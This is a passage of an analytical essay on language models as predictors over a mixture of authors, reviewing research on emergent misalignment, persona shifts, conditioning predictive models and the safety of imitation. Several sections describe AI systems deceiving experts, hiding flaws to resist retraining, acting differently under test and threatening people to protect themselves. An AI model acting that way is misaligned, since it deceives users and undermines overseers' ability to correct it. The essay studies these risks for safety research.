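A person who reads a model's output can decide not to act on it. When a program automatically sends the email, runs the code or moves the piece, nobody gets that chance. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves. The predictions are commentary if a newspaper prints them beside a diagram, but if somebody plays them on a board, the model serves as a chess player and can win games. It can do this without preferring winning to losing, because the grandmaster it predicts picks moves that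 win.

The earlier inequality also applies to whole games. Suppose the grandmaster makes 40 moves in a game, and the model's excess log loss averages 0.0005 per move in the positions that arise in his games. The total is 0.02, so the total variation distance is at most 0.1. If he beats a certain opponent 80 per cent of the time, the model beats that opponent between 70 and 90 per cent of the time.

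Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an imitator's shortfall need not grow with the number of steps if it trains on log loss. Older theory allowed the shortfall to grow with the square of the number of steps, because one odd move can lead to a position that the grandmaster would never have reached, where the model predicts him less well. The proof assumes that the total payoff has a fixed range, that the imitator can represent the demonstrator's way of acting, and that the set of ways of acting it can represent isn't too complex. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with longer tasks.

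The imitator in this result never sees the payoff, but it gets close to the demonstrator's total payoff whatever the payoff measures, even if the demonstrator is bad at the task. So the theorem applies to the money a con artist collects over a long correspondence as well as to distance walked, provided the imitator sees what the con artist saw.

Douglas and colleagues warn that a model that predicts an expert well usually does not make an equally capable agent. They describe a trader who always profits because he knows whether a share is about to rise or fall and buys or sells accordingly. A model trained on his trades, without his information, correctly gives each action a probability of one half. If it trades by sampling from its predictions, it makes money only half the time. Its results are poor even though its predictions are perfect, for the same reason that the predicted letters named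 the wrong banks.

This gap reduces harm when the model's target is harmful, but increases it when the target is careful. Suppose one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin, and a doctor checks each chart and gives those patients another drug. A model that imitates the doctor but can't see the charts gives the other drug to a random tenth of patients. About nine patients in every hundred then get penicillin despite their allergy, although the doctor would have harmed none of them. I think the second case is more worrying, because people are more likely to put a model in charge of something if its target is careful.

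*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator meant to keep events close to what they would have been under the demonstrator, even in a world that never restarts, where one mistake can lead to completely different events. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every available action, and the leftover probability is the chance that it queries the demonstrator instead of acting on its own. These queries quickly become rare. This is a sensible precaution when the demonstrator is safe, but if the demonstrator were the con artist, it would only make the imitator reproduce the fraud more faithfully.

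### What indifference does buy

The payment-seeking machine still does more harm than the predictor. The predictor that gave the letters probabilities of 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13 made mistakes that happened to make its letters less effective than the con artist's. Another predictor's mistakes might have made its letters more effective, but they have no tendency to do so. The payment-seeking machine always sends A, so it defrauds 30 per cent of readers rather than 25. If it can produce a letter that works on 60 per cent, it sends that one instead. For the predictor, a letter better than any the con artist would write is an error that training penalises, so the con artist's skill roughly limits the harm the predictor does.

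A predictor without goals also has nothing to coordinate its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues focus on harms that require many wrong answers to fit together, possibly across many users. Suppose a theft succeeds only if a predictor wrongly reports a low risk on 20 separate checks. If it makes each error independently with probability 0.05, the chance of all 20 is about one in 10²⁶. A predictor whose goal is to make the theft succeed can report a low risk every time.

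That tiny figure depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, and honest errors can share a cause, as with the banks that rarely report fraud. But an honest error of this kind doesn't change when people look for it, so investigators can find it by running similar cases through the predictor. A goal-directed predictor may give the right answers for as long as its inputs look like a test.

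Bengio and colleagues use the same idea to bound the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training has favoured some over others, and C is the factor by which training might raise that share. In an invented example where R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors, and C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring dangerous predictors. The bound is reassuring only if both expectations hold, which is hard to check for a real network.

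An outcome-insensitive predictor has no motive to resist correction. If the investigators discover that it underestimates fraud and announce that they will retrain it tomorrow, its answers today stay the same. The payment-seeking machine has a reason to hide the flaw or persuade them that retraining would be a mistake.

These benefits concern the predictor's own errors and motives, but the agents it predicts can have errors and motives of their own. Five letters sampled one after another can follow a single plan, because the con artist's real letters follow one. If the input mentions that the bank is about to close his account, the next letter may be his attempt to stop it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that science fiction often features an AI that attacks humans to protect itself, and that a model with a suitable prompt will play that part. If the model can send email, the character's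 threats go out as real messages. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that you probably shouldn't trust a human who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, even though the human isn't one.

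## How the input decides which agent is predicted

The predictor printed a con artist's letter because the investigators had fed it three of his. If they had fed it three letters from a genuine solicitor, the same predictor would have printed a solicitor's letter, because its evidence about who was writing would have been different.

### A weighted mixture of authors

A text predictor's forecast is an average over the authors who might be writing:

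P(text | input) = Σ P(author | input) × P(text | author, input),

where the sum runs over all possible authors. The terms P(author | input) are the weights of the mixture. Bayes' rule makes each weight proportional to P(author) × P(input | author). A new input changes the weights on the authors. It leaves the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) exactly as they were, and the training objective too.

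Suppose manipulative authors make up 1 per cent of the prior, and an input is 50 times more likely to precede their writing than anyone else's. The input raises the odds that a manipulative author is writing from 1 to 99 to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34 per cent. The predictor then prints a first sentence that manipulative authors are five times more likely than others to write. When the program adds this sentence to the input, the odds rise to 250 to 99, a probability of about 72 per cent.

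Feeding the predictor's own text back into it does not, on average, change the weight on manipulative authors. Suppose manipulative authors open with that sentence half the time and other authors one time in ten. The predictor then prints it in 23 per cent of runs, and in those runs the weight on manipulative authors rises from 34 to 72 per cent. In the other 77 per cent, the different opening lowers the weight to 22 per cent, so the average over all runs is still 34. The feedback makes each reply consistent with itself, so a reply that begins manipulatively will probably continue that way. The average does change if people select among the openings. A user who finds the other openings dull and regenerates until that sentence appears will get a manipulative author 72 per cent of the time.

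Saying that the model predicts an author is a simplification. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a capable language model simulates only a single writer, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They compare the process that collects training data to a camera pointed at the world, and the model predicts what the camera will record. For example, fraudulent letters often appear online on pages that warn about them, so a model given three of them might continue with advice from the police.

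The comparison also explains why nobody can stipulate an honest author. The input shows only that certain words appeared, and those words may be false. If 60 per cent of genuine letters and 90 per cent of fraudulent ones include a line saying that they come from a regulated solicitor, adding that line raises the odds of fraud by half. The implications of an observation also depend on the model's other information. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model is given a report that one of them has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. It may infer that he went home to his family if it has little data about him, or that there was an earthquake if its data show that he grew up there.

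### Three ways to bring in a manipulative author

Someone who teaches a course on fraud might ask for a typical advance-fee letter. That request could be 10,000 times more likely to come before a con artist's text than before anyone else's, which would raise the probability that the predicted author is a con artist from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The user wanted this kind of author and knows what kind of text the machine has produced.

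A user's wording can also suggest a manipulative author by accident. Suppose a nervous user opens with "The last assistant lied to me. Are you going to lie too?" In fiction, at least, a machine that hears this question is rather likely to be a liar. If the opening is five times likelier before a deceitful reply, the weight goes from 1 per cent to about 5, and three independent hints of that strength would take it to 56. The user asked for nothing of the kind and can't see the weights. (A request that only a very capable author could satisfy also shifts the weights, even if its wording is neutral.)

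In other cases the text comes from a third party, as when an assistant summarises a web page or answers an email that its user didn't write and may not have read. Whoever wrote the text may or may not have had aims that concern the assistant. An ideal predictor would treat the text as something the author of the reply is reading, and would keep predicting that author. If a detective's report quotes a con artist's letter, for example, the predictor would still expect the detective's own writing after the quotation.

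Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether models draw this distinction. They presented eight pieces of harmful advice about money or extreme sports either as earlier replies by the assistant or as documents to consult. They then asked 64 general questions and counted the replies that a judge model rated as misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice for each subject. On a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, presenting the advice as the assistant's own replies made misaligned replies more common, by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 points for sports advice. When the same words appeared as documents, fewer than 1 per cent of replies were misaligned. The gap barely shrank when the researchers dropped every question close to the subject of the advice.

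A question-and-answer layout made no difference if the input labelled the answers as bad examples or as someone else's. The advice had an effect when the input presented it as behaviour to continue. We would expect this from the mixture, because the advice is evidence about the author of the reply only in that case. But models vary a great deal. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points on the financial advice, and several other models showed none. Liu and colleagues didn't test text that someone had adapted to get round the distinction, so their low figure for documents doesn't show how safe the models are against a determined third party.

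### When the output becomes evidence

A predictor that samples one sentence at a time and adds each to its input produces a correct sample of a whole document. It makes an error when it uses its own output as evidence about something outside the document. In the earlier example, it printed letter C at random and then assigned a probability of 88 per cent to the real author having dealt in identities.

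*Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Ortega and colleagues, traced this kind of error to hidden factors that influence both what an expert does and what happens next, like the private information of the share trader described earlier. Their remedy is to treat each action, once the model has generated it, as an intervention set from outside, so that the model learns only from the action's effects. This requires knowing which parts of the sequence cause which others. The error doesn't arise without hidden factors, and Ortega and colleagues think it may not matter much in many practical domains.

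In 2024 Douglas and colleagues demonstrated the error with a 15-switch padlock. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game and five have a random one. The experts in the training data know the whole code. The model can learn the ten fixed settings but has to guess the other five. Because the experts always enter the right code, the model learns that the lock opens after the last switch. When it plays, it predicts success even after its own random guesses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and true chance of the lock opening was 1.39.

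They then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures marked. The gap fell to 0.18, but the share of locks the model opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because nothing in the new games revealed the five random settings. The player in these games doesn't know the code, so the model learned to stop treating the player's flips as if they reflected that knowledge, which corrected its forecast of its own success. A larger network trained on more expert games would still make the original mistake, because the model's predictions about experts were already correct.

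The other failure that Douglas and colleagues describe concerns the player's skill. In their card game, a model conditioned on winning avoided the best opening because the average player wastes it. They call this predictor-policy incoherence, since the model chooses its first move as if a weaker player would make the rest. Their remedy is to train the model further on its own games, which they tested on noughts and crosses with a small model trained on all 255,168 possible games. Moving first against a random opponent, with a draw counted as half a win, the model averaged 0.57 points per game without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on winning. Two rounds of further training raised its average to 0.83. In the games used for this training, the model's own moves followed the strong openings, so those openings no longer looked like wasted chances. However, the direct measure of incoherence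 didn't fall steadily, and the proof guarantees that it will only after many rounds.

Douglas and colleagues suggested that both failures might help explain why language models invent facts and need careful prompting, but they experimented only with small models and games. Developers now routinely train assistants on the assistants' own outputs, so the results probably describe a purely pre-trained model better than a finished assistant.

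### How examples and conversations shift a model's character

Some experiments measure the weights on characters more directly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3.1 8B a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say. The statements came from tests for five kinds of character, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Before each question, they put up to 128 examples answered in character. The model's answers changed slowly over the first few examples, then abruptly, then levelled off.

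Adding up evidence in a mixture produces this curve. If the character has a prior of 1 per cent and each example doubles its odds, its probability is about 7 per cent after three examples, 56 per cent after seven and 91 per cent after ten. In the researchers' model, each further example counts for somewhat less than the one before, so the probability rises more slowly. They also shifted the network's internal activity in a direction associated with the character, and treated this as a change to the prior. Their formula, which adds the logarithms of the prior odds and of the evidence, predicted the network's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. The fit is impressive, but it was to yes-or-no answers from small models. Other mechanisms could also produce an S-shaped curve, so the fit is better evidence that the answers change as a mixture's would than that the network contains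 a mixture.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied shifts in character that happen in conversation without anyone requesting them. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the average for the models' normal behaviour. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, measures how far a model is from its usual character as a helpful assistant.

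Other language models then played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues found that messages that disclosed distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings tended to move it away from its usual character, while requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept it close.

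One of their results fits the mixture less well. The content of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In an ideal mixture, evidence from earlier messages would continue to affect the prediction. Here the latest message seems to have most of the influence on where the reply falls, although that message also reflects what came before it.

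To test whether a shift along the axis makes harm more likely, the researchers asked each model to play a role, then made one of 440 requests for harmful help in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the usual assistant character, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon complied more often. The axis therefore measures how much weight has shifted away from the assistant, but indicates little about which character received it.

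### What further training changes

All of these effects depend on the input, so a fresh conversation removes them. But further training changes the parameters, so its effects can appear whatever the next user types. This is like changing the mixture's prior over authors.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security holes, made it malicious on unrelated subjects. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code had no such effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational.

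*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

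To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. They called the strongest a "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

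Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Adjusting single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for texts linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that narrow training strengthens characters the model had already learned from human writing.

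Input and training may act on the same internal quantities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a "persona vector" for a trait such as sycophancy as the difference between a model's average internal activity on two contrasting sets of responses. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which instructions, examples in the input and further training all moved a model along the same persona vectors.

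### A changed target or dispositions of its own

Marks and colleagues describe several interpretations of these results. In one, a trained assistant is still a predictor, and training has only changed the character it predicts. Each training example is evidence about that character, and fine-tuning roughly conditions the model on that evidence. Hubinger and colleagues had already described fine-tuning as a way of conditioning a model.

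This view explains why the framing of the training data matters so much. Suppose a malicious programmer inserts a security hole in half of all programs and an ordinary programmer does so in 1 per cent. An insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises a prior probability of 1 per cent to 34 per cent. If the user has asked for an insecure program, both programmers will write one, so the odds don't change. Consistent with this, models trained on the same insecure code with prompts that explicitly request it do not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a model trained to use archaic bird names also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Nothing in the training was about states, but someone who uses those bird names probably lived then.

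Results from reinforcement learning support the same view. A grader's score carries far less information than thousands of written answers, yet it was enough to produce broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a weak signal could do this by drawing on a character the model could already represent.

Some people hold the opposing view that the network has its own goals and the assistant is only a mask. They often picture the network as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. Networks can acquire goal-directed behaviour without characters to imitate, since some have learned chess and Go from random starting parameters. Marks and colleagues think this is less necessary in language models, because training can more easily reuse the characters these models already represent. They also report that Claude models mostly behave like plain predictors outside the usual dialogue format.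 When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file.

The same researchers found a result that is hard to explain as pure prediction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a person tosses a coin to choose the assistant's next task. Heads meant a harmless sum about dice, and tails meant helping with a mass poisoning. When the model completed the person's sentence about how the coin had landed, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it consistently favoured the side that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the stage that turns a predictor into an assistant, the model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

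This is much like the coin toss that decided which bank account to audit, where an outcome-insensitive predictor had to give both sides the same probability. Claude fails that test. This is strong evidence against the claim that post-training leaves the predictor of human text unaltered, but it doesn't show whose preference the result reflects. The network may have acquired the assistant's preferences, the assistant's traits may have carried over into text that the model writes for other people, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out the way the assistant prefers. Changing the stakes described in the text wouldn't separate these explanations, because a predictor of such stories would respond to the new stakes too.

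There are also intermediate cases, in which the choice of character serves a goal that no character has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Both characters are honest, since Bob doesn't know who won, but the system as a whole deceives its user solely by changing the characters' weights in the mixture.

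Others doubt that a list of characters is the right starting point. *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs*, a forum post, compares the question to how people understand themselves. People use evidence about their past behaviour to form a sense of who they are, but they can also reflect on it, and the post argues that narrowing down a fixed set of personalities describes this process poorly. According to the post, AI systems will probably have more room for such reflection in future. If so, a system could settle into a character that no author in its training data had, so the sum over authors would have no term for it.

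Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Its completeness matters in practice because, if the assistant character is the only source of goals, developers can concentrate on getting that character right. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give goals outside any character more opportunity to form. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression is that the account predicted behaviour as well at the end of the year as at the start, though they offer no measurements.

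## Questions whose likeliest answer has a manipulative author

A user can get a predictor to produce a manipulative author's writing without quoting or hinting at such an author. Asking for something that people hardly ever produce may be enough. Hubinger and colleagues imagine researchers who, hoping to save a year's work, ask a predictor for a full solution to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) published a year from now. People are very unlikely to solve the whole problem in a year, so any history that contains such a text is improbable. The likeliest of these histories may be one in which a deceptive AI wrote the text to manipulate whoever reads the prediction.

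### How a demanding request selects its author

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems write 0.1 per cent of the texts that might answer the request. Their texts meet the demand once in 100, and human texts meet it once in a million. Out of a billion candidate texts, AI systems write a million, of which 10,000 meet the demand. People write the other 999 million, of which 999 do. So

P(AI author | meets the demand) = 10,000 / (10,000 + 999) ≈ 0.91.

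If the request were easier, and one in a thousand human texts met it, the probability of an AI author would be only 1 per cent.

Chess shows the same effect with real authors. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong game in 1990 most likely came from two exceptional human players, while by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a machine. They also had GPT-3.5, a language model of that time, write an article on the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the top of the article instead, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have treated its own text as evidence of a machine author, although its later training may also have inclined it to call itself an AI.

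The calculation gives the probability of an AI author, but an AI author need not be malign. If one AI text in ten has a malign author, and malign authors are no better than others at meeting the demand, the probability of a malign author is 9 per cent. But users can condition only on what they could observe, such as experts endorsing the text. A deceptive AI can get that endorsement by fooling the experts, without solving the problem as an honest AI must. Suppose this makes malign texts nine times as likely to pass as other AI texts, while the overall rate for AI texts stays at one in 100. Half of the AI texts that pass are then malign, and the probability of a malign author rises to 45 per cent.

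A more ordinary explanation for a text that claims to solve alignment is that somebody wrote it as a joke or as fiction. Such a text would be useless rather than dangerous. Users can rule out this explanation by adding conditions, such as detailed technical reviews and signed statements from researchers. But each condition makes the text harder for people to produce, so it may also make an AI author more likely.

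The predictor may try to predict what a malign superintelligence would write even if it has never seen text by one. It only has to give some probability to the existence of such systems, and a demanding request raises that probability. It can't reproduce a superintelligent author's text exactly, but Hubinger and colleagues think its best guess could still be quite dangerous. This seems right if readers trust the text, though the guess can be only as manipulative as the predictor's abilities allow. A predictor with human-level skill would produce something like a skilled human's attempt at manipulation, with the added danger that readers would think they were looking at a breakthrough.

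All of this assumes that the predictor really forecasts next year. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models mostly wrote what someone in the present might write under a future date. GPT-3.5, for instance, often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022. But predicting the present doesn't remove the problem, because people are even less likely to have solved alignment now than by next year.

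Asking about next year is fairly safe if malign AI systems are unlikely to exist then, but in that case the researchers also have less need of the answer. If such systems are likely to exist, the answer is likely to come from one of them.

### Authors who know about the prediction

The deceptive AI might write only for the people around it. Suppose it wants next year's researchers to adopt a flawed safety method. A text that persuades them will probably also persuade this year's researchers if a predictor shows it to them early. As with the con artist's letter, the AI doesn't need to know that the predictor exists.

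The AI might also write for the people who consult the predictor. According to Hubinger and colleagues, it would only have to publish something that would manipulate them if a predictor showed it to them now. This is a strange motive, because an AI next year can't change its own past. It gains only if it cares about the world in which people read the prediction, perhaps because it suspects that it exists only as part of a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign systems wouldn't care about that world, but the danger remains if some would and the predictor predicts that they would.

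When a target agent writes to influence the predictor's readers, it is harder to tell whether the predictor has goals of its own or is only predicting an agent that does. The agent, not the predictor, chooses the text for its effect on the user. Suppose developers tell a predictor the result of a coin toss. On heads, a safety team will build whatever the predicted text recommends, and on tails they will lock the text in a drawer. If the target agent is a deceptive AI that can find out the result, it writes a persuasive plan for heads and may not bother for tails. A faithful predictor then prints different texts for the two results. It therefore looks goal-directed on a test that varies what a report causes, even though it has no goals.

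In the sealed-envelope case, the con artist had already posted his letter, so he couldn't adapt it to the reader of the report, but an author in the future can look up the coin toss. Destroying the record would help only a little, because a capable author could infer the result from what the safety team did next. The developers should also ask the predictor about sealed envelopes and other things that no such author can influence. If those answers change with the reader too, the predictor itself has the preference. If only the answers about future AI change, the target could explain it, but so could a goal-directed predictor that misreports only on those questions because its misreports could be attributed to the target.

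People can also anticipate being predicted. A con artist who learned that investigators were using a predictor could plant misleading details in his next letter. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that bases its decisions on a predicted interview with Bill Gates. If the questions are peculiar enough, the predicted Gates might conclude that he is in a simulation, and nobody knows how he would answer after that. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking questions that would be plausible in the real world.

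Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more extreme possibility they call anthropic capture. A future malign AI might run so many simulations of the predictor that the predictor assigns a high probability to its own data coming from a simulation. The AI could then influence the predictions by changing what happens in the simulations. Choosing conditions carefully doesn't help, because anything users condition on could also happen in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor with a fixed, physical model of how people collected its data, and they think developers would probably have to inspect the predictor's internals to confirm that it had one.

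### Conditions that favour a human author

The obvious remedy is to describe a world in which powerful AI is rare. The user might ask only about the next few weeks, or condition on a disaster that destroys the factories that make computer chips. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. If such a condition made AI authors a hundred times rarer and changed nothing else, the probability of an AI author in the example would fall from 91 to 9 per cent. But shortening the period also makes a human solution less likely, which raises the probability again.

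These conditions are also limited by the probability the predictor gives to a malign superintelligence already existing. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a system could fake any observation. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of its existence at one in 1,000. If the user conditions on something that would otherwise happen one time in 20, the probability of a hidden superintelligence rises to about 2 per cent. If the user conditions on something with a chance of one in a million, it rises to 99.9 per cent, because the evidence is then far more likely to be faked than real. These results depend on the predictor's estimates of the chances, which may differ from the user's.

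Predicting the past lowers the minimum probability of a manipulative author, since people in an earlier year had less reason to suspect a hidden superintelligence. Developers could train only on old data and ask about the years up to the present, but they would lose much of their data and could not ask about the future. If they trained on recent data and then conditioned on a nuclear war in 2020, the condition would contradict the training data. The predictor might then treat the text as fiction, or as evidence that a superintelligence had tampered with the past.

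Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the predictor learns never to predict an AI author. But a single missed document would give the predictor evidence that an author can be an AI, and nobody knows how to control exactly what a model learns about how its data was collected. Hubinger and colleagues add the possibly fatal objection that a malign superintelligence could get people to write the text for it.

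Another approach is to accept AI authors but try to make them benign, for example by conditioning on every major laboratory having adopted a safer way of building AI. But the user would need to know which way is safer, and could then build the safer system directly. Conditioning can still add things the real world may lack, such as better coordination between laboratories. However, if the predictor is certain that the method doesn't work, a report of its success becomes evidence of error or manipulation. The paper presents this approach as more useful as a backstop than as the main defence.

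Users could also divide the research into parts that people could plausibly finish soon, and run a separate prediction for each. They can't then feed one answer into the next prediction, because a year's research that appears overnight is harder to explain than research that took a year. Running many predictions can also increase the risk. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a malign author, the chance of at least one such author in 100 runs is 63 per cent. If the predictor already knows whether malign authors are common and only the users are unsure, the chance stays at 1 per cent for all 100 together.

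Users could ask the smaller question of which conditions are safe. People are more likely to work that out than to solve alignment, so a human author is more plausible. But users still need a reason to trust the answer, and the predicted researchers may conclude that no safe conditions exist.

The simplest option is to ask the predictor for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest working through a list of increasingly unlikely conditions and stopping when the output no longer improves. At that point the predictor has reached the limit of its skill, so going further only makes an AI author more probable. They concede that this limits users to what some conceivable group of people could achieve, but hope this is enough to help align the next generation of systems.

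Asking for less seems the most dependable of these remedies because it reduces AI authors' advantage in meeting the request, whereas the others mostly depend on what the predictor believes about a world nobody has seen. But asking for less gives weaker protection as AI text becomes more common. If AI systems write half of all candidate texts and are no better than people at meeting the request, the author is still an AI half the time.

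If none of this works, users could assume that the author is malign and accept only a proof that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because few useful answers take that form, the checking program may have flaws, and someone may read the text anyway.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that a very capable imitator of humans would threaten human survival. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone.

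One argument they answer, which Yudkowsky made in 2008, concerns the planner that decides which calculations a predictor runs. It holds that this planner has accuracy as its goal, that complete control over humanity would help with most goals, and that the planner will therefore seek control. Cohen and Hutter call the planner a subagent and reply in seven steps:

- A. To pursue a goal, the subagent must have beliefs about what its actions cause.
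- B. If two models of those effects both fit its past, and one is much simpler, the subagent is unlikely to take the complicated one seriously.
- C. The takeover argument assumes that the subagent uses Model M, in which its actions control a computer on Earth. A much simpler Model N is available.
- D. Model N includes only the effects of an action inside the computation, and only until that computation finishes.
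- E. None of the subagent's actions has ever had a visible effect outside the computation before it finished.
- F. Model N therefore accounts for everything the subagent's past actions have done.
- G. So the subagent will not understand its actions to affect the outside world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M adds complexity even for a subagent that already knows a great deal about Earth, including the computer it runs on. To choose an action, the subagent must evaluate actions it might take but doesn't, and its knowledge of Earth covers only the actions it does take. Model M therefore needs extra rules for how each possible action changes the state of one particular machine. A computation might in principle affect the world by disturbing its hardware, but the subagent would need a reason to try this for the first time, and Model N doesn't provide one.

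The argument is persuasive for a predictor trained on a fixed record, where the right answer exists before the computation starts, but weaker for live forecasts. Cohen and Hutter say nothing after the prediction matters to the subagent's goal of accuracy. In the bank run, however, the announcement changes the outcome that determines the score. A subagent trained on many such cases would have evidence that Model N leaves something out.

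The argument fails when it is applied to the deceptive AI in the predicted world instead of the subagent. Premises A and B still hold, because that AI also needs beliefs about its actions and may also prefer simple models. D is only a definition. But C and E fail, because this AI acts in the predicted world, where people have been reading its messages and responding to them. Model N doesn't fit that history, so F fails too, and G doesn't follow. The predictor's own subagent may know nothing of any outside effect and still accurately predict what an author who does know would write.

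Cohen and Hutter answer the objection that predicting a planner requires planning by saying that a plan worked out inside the predictor does nothing until someone carries it out. This reply has a similar limit, because the deceptive AI's text is the predictor's output, and researchers asked for it because they intended to use it.

Cohen and Hutter also start by assuming that the target is human. If the predictor treats everything in its data as human writing, it will answer the request for an alignment solution with what a person would write, and the selection effect disappears. They argue that even a person writing a story about a superintelligence couldn't include a plan that would really take over the world, because people can't produce such plans. This part of their case does bear on the predicted author, since it rules out an AI author. It succeeds only if the predictor gives almost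 no probability to AI authors, and the GPT-3.5 article suggests that even an early model might give them more.

Cohen and Hutter come closest to discussing a target that anticipates its predictor when they address a 2016 argument by Christiano. He imagined intelligent beings outside our world who broadcast data that happen to match human behaviour. A predictor that took seriously the possibility that these beings produced its data would also reproduce any well-timed "mistakes" they inserted to serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that such beings would have to pick our world at random from the worlds worth exploiting, and that a simpler hypothesis leaves out the beings and takes the data to come directly from one of those worlds. If the version with the beings were simpler, people should also believe that a demon had staged everything they have seen.

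That reply works because the beings explain nothing that the simpler hypothesis doesn't. A deceptive AI on Earth would help explain a text that meets the demand, because in the example an AI text is 10,000 times as likely as a human one to meet it. The AI hypothesis is less likely to begin with because it is more complex, but a sufficiently demanding request can outweigh that.

### Newer replies

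One objection to Cohen and Hutter's starting point is that no human has ever had the chance to take over the world, so the record doesn't show what a person with that power would do. This matters more if developers run a million copies of an imitator at high speed than if the imitator has only human abilities, because the copies together have options that nobody in their data ever had.

Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to agents built from imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), which they wrote with Bengio and Russell, examines a common way of controlling such agents. Developers train a predictor further by reinforcement learning, but penalise it for moving away from its original predictions, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't reliably restrain the agent when the original predictor is a Bayesian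 imitator. A malign author in the mixture would matter here, as a small calculation suggests. If the original predictor gives that author a weight of 1 per cent, an agent that always writes as that author has a divergence of at most −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, however long the text is, so a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, addressed the possibility that a posterior explains its data through a hidden strategic actor. They again rely on coordinated errors being rare, but define an error as a departure from the posterior. If the posterior favours a deceptive author, a predictor that faithfully reports this makes no error, so the argument gives no protection.

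For that case, Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the exact posterior would be safe when combined with a *guardrail*, a check that withholds an output if its predicted risk of harm is too high. The posterior must therefore assign a high risk of harm to the deceptive author's text, and they leave open whether a finite dataset would contain enough information for that. They also set aside the possibility that someone engineers the prior or the data so that the posterior itself steers people toward harm.

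## Asking what is true instead of what someone would say

Asking for the con artist's next letter or next year's alignment paper means asking for text that some author would write, so the answer is only as trustworthy as that author. The investigators could instead ask for the probability that the teacher's cousin left her any money.

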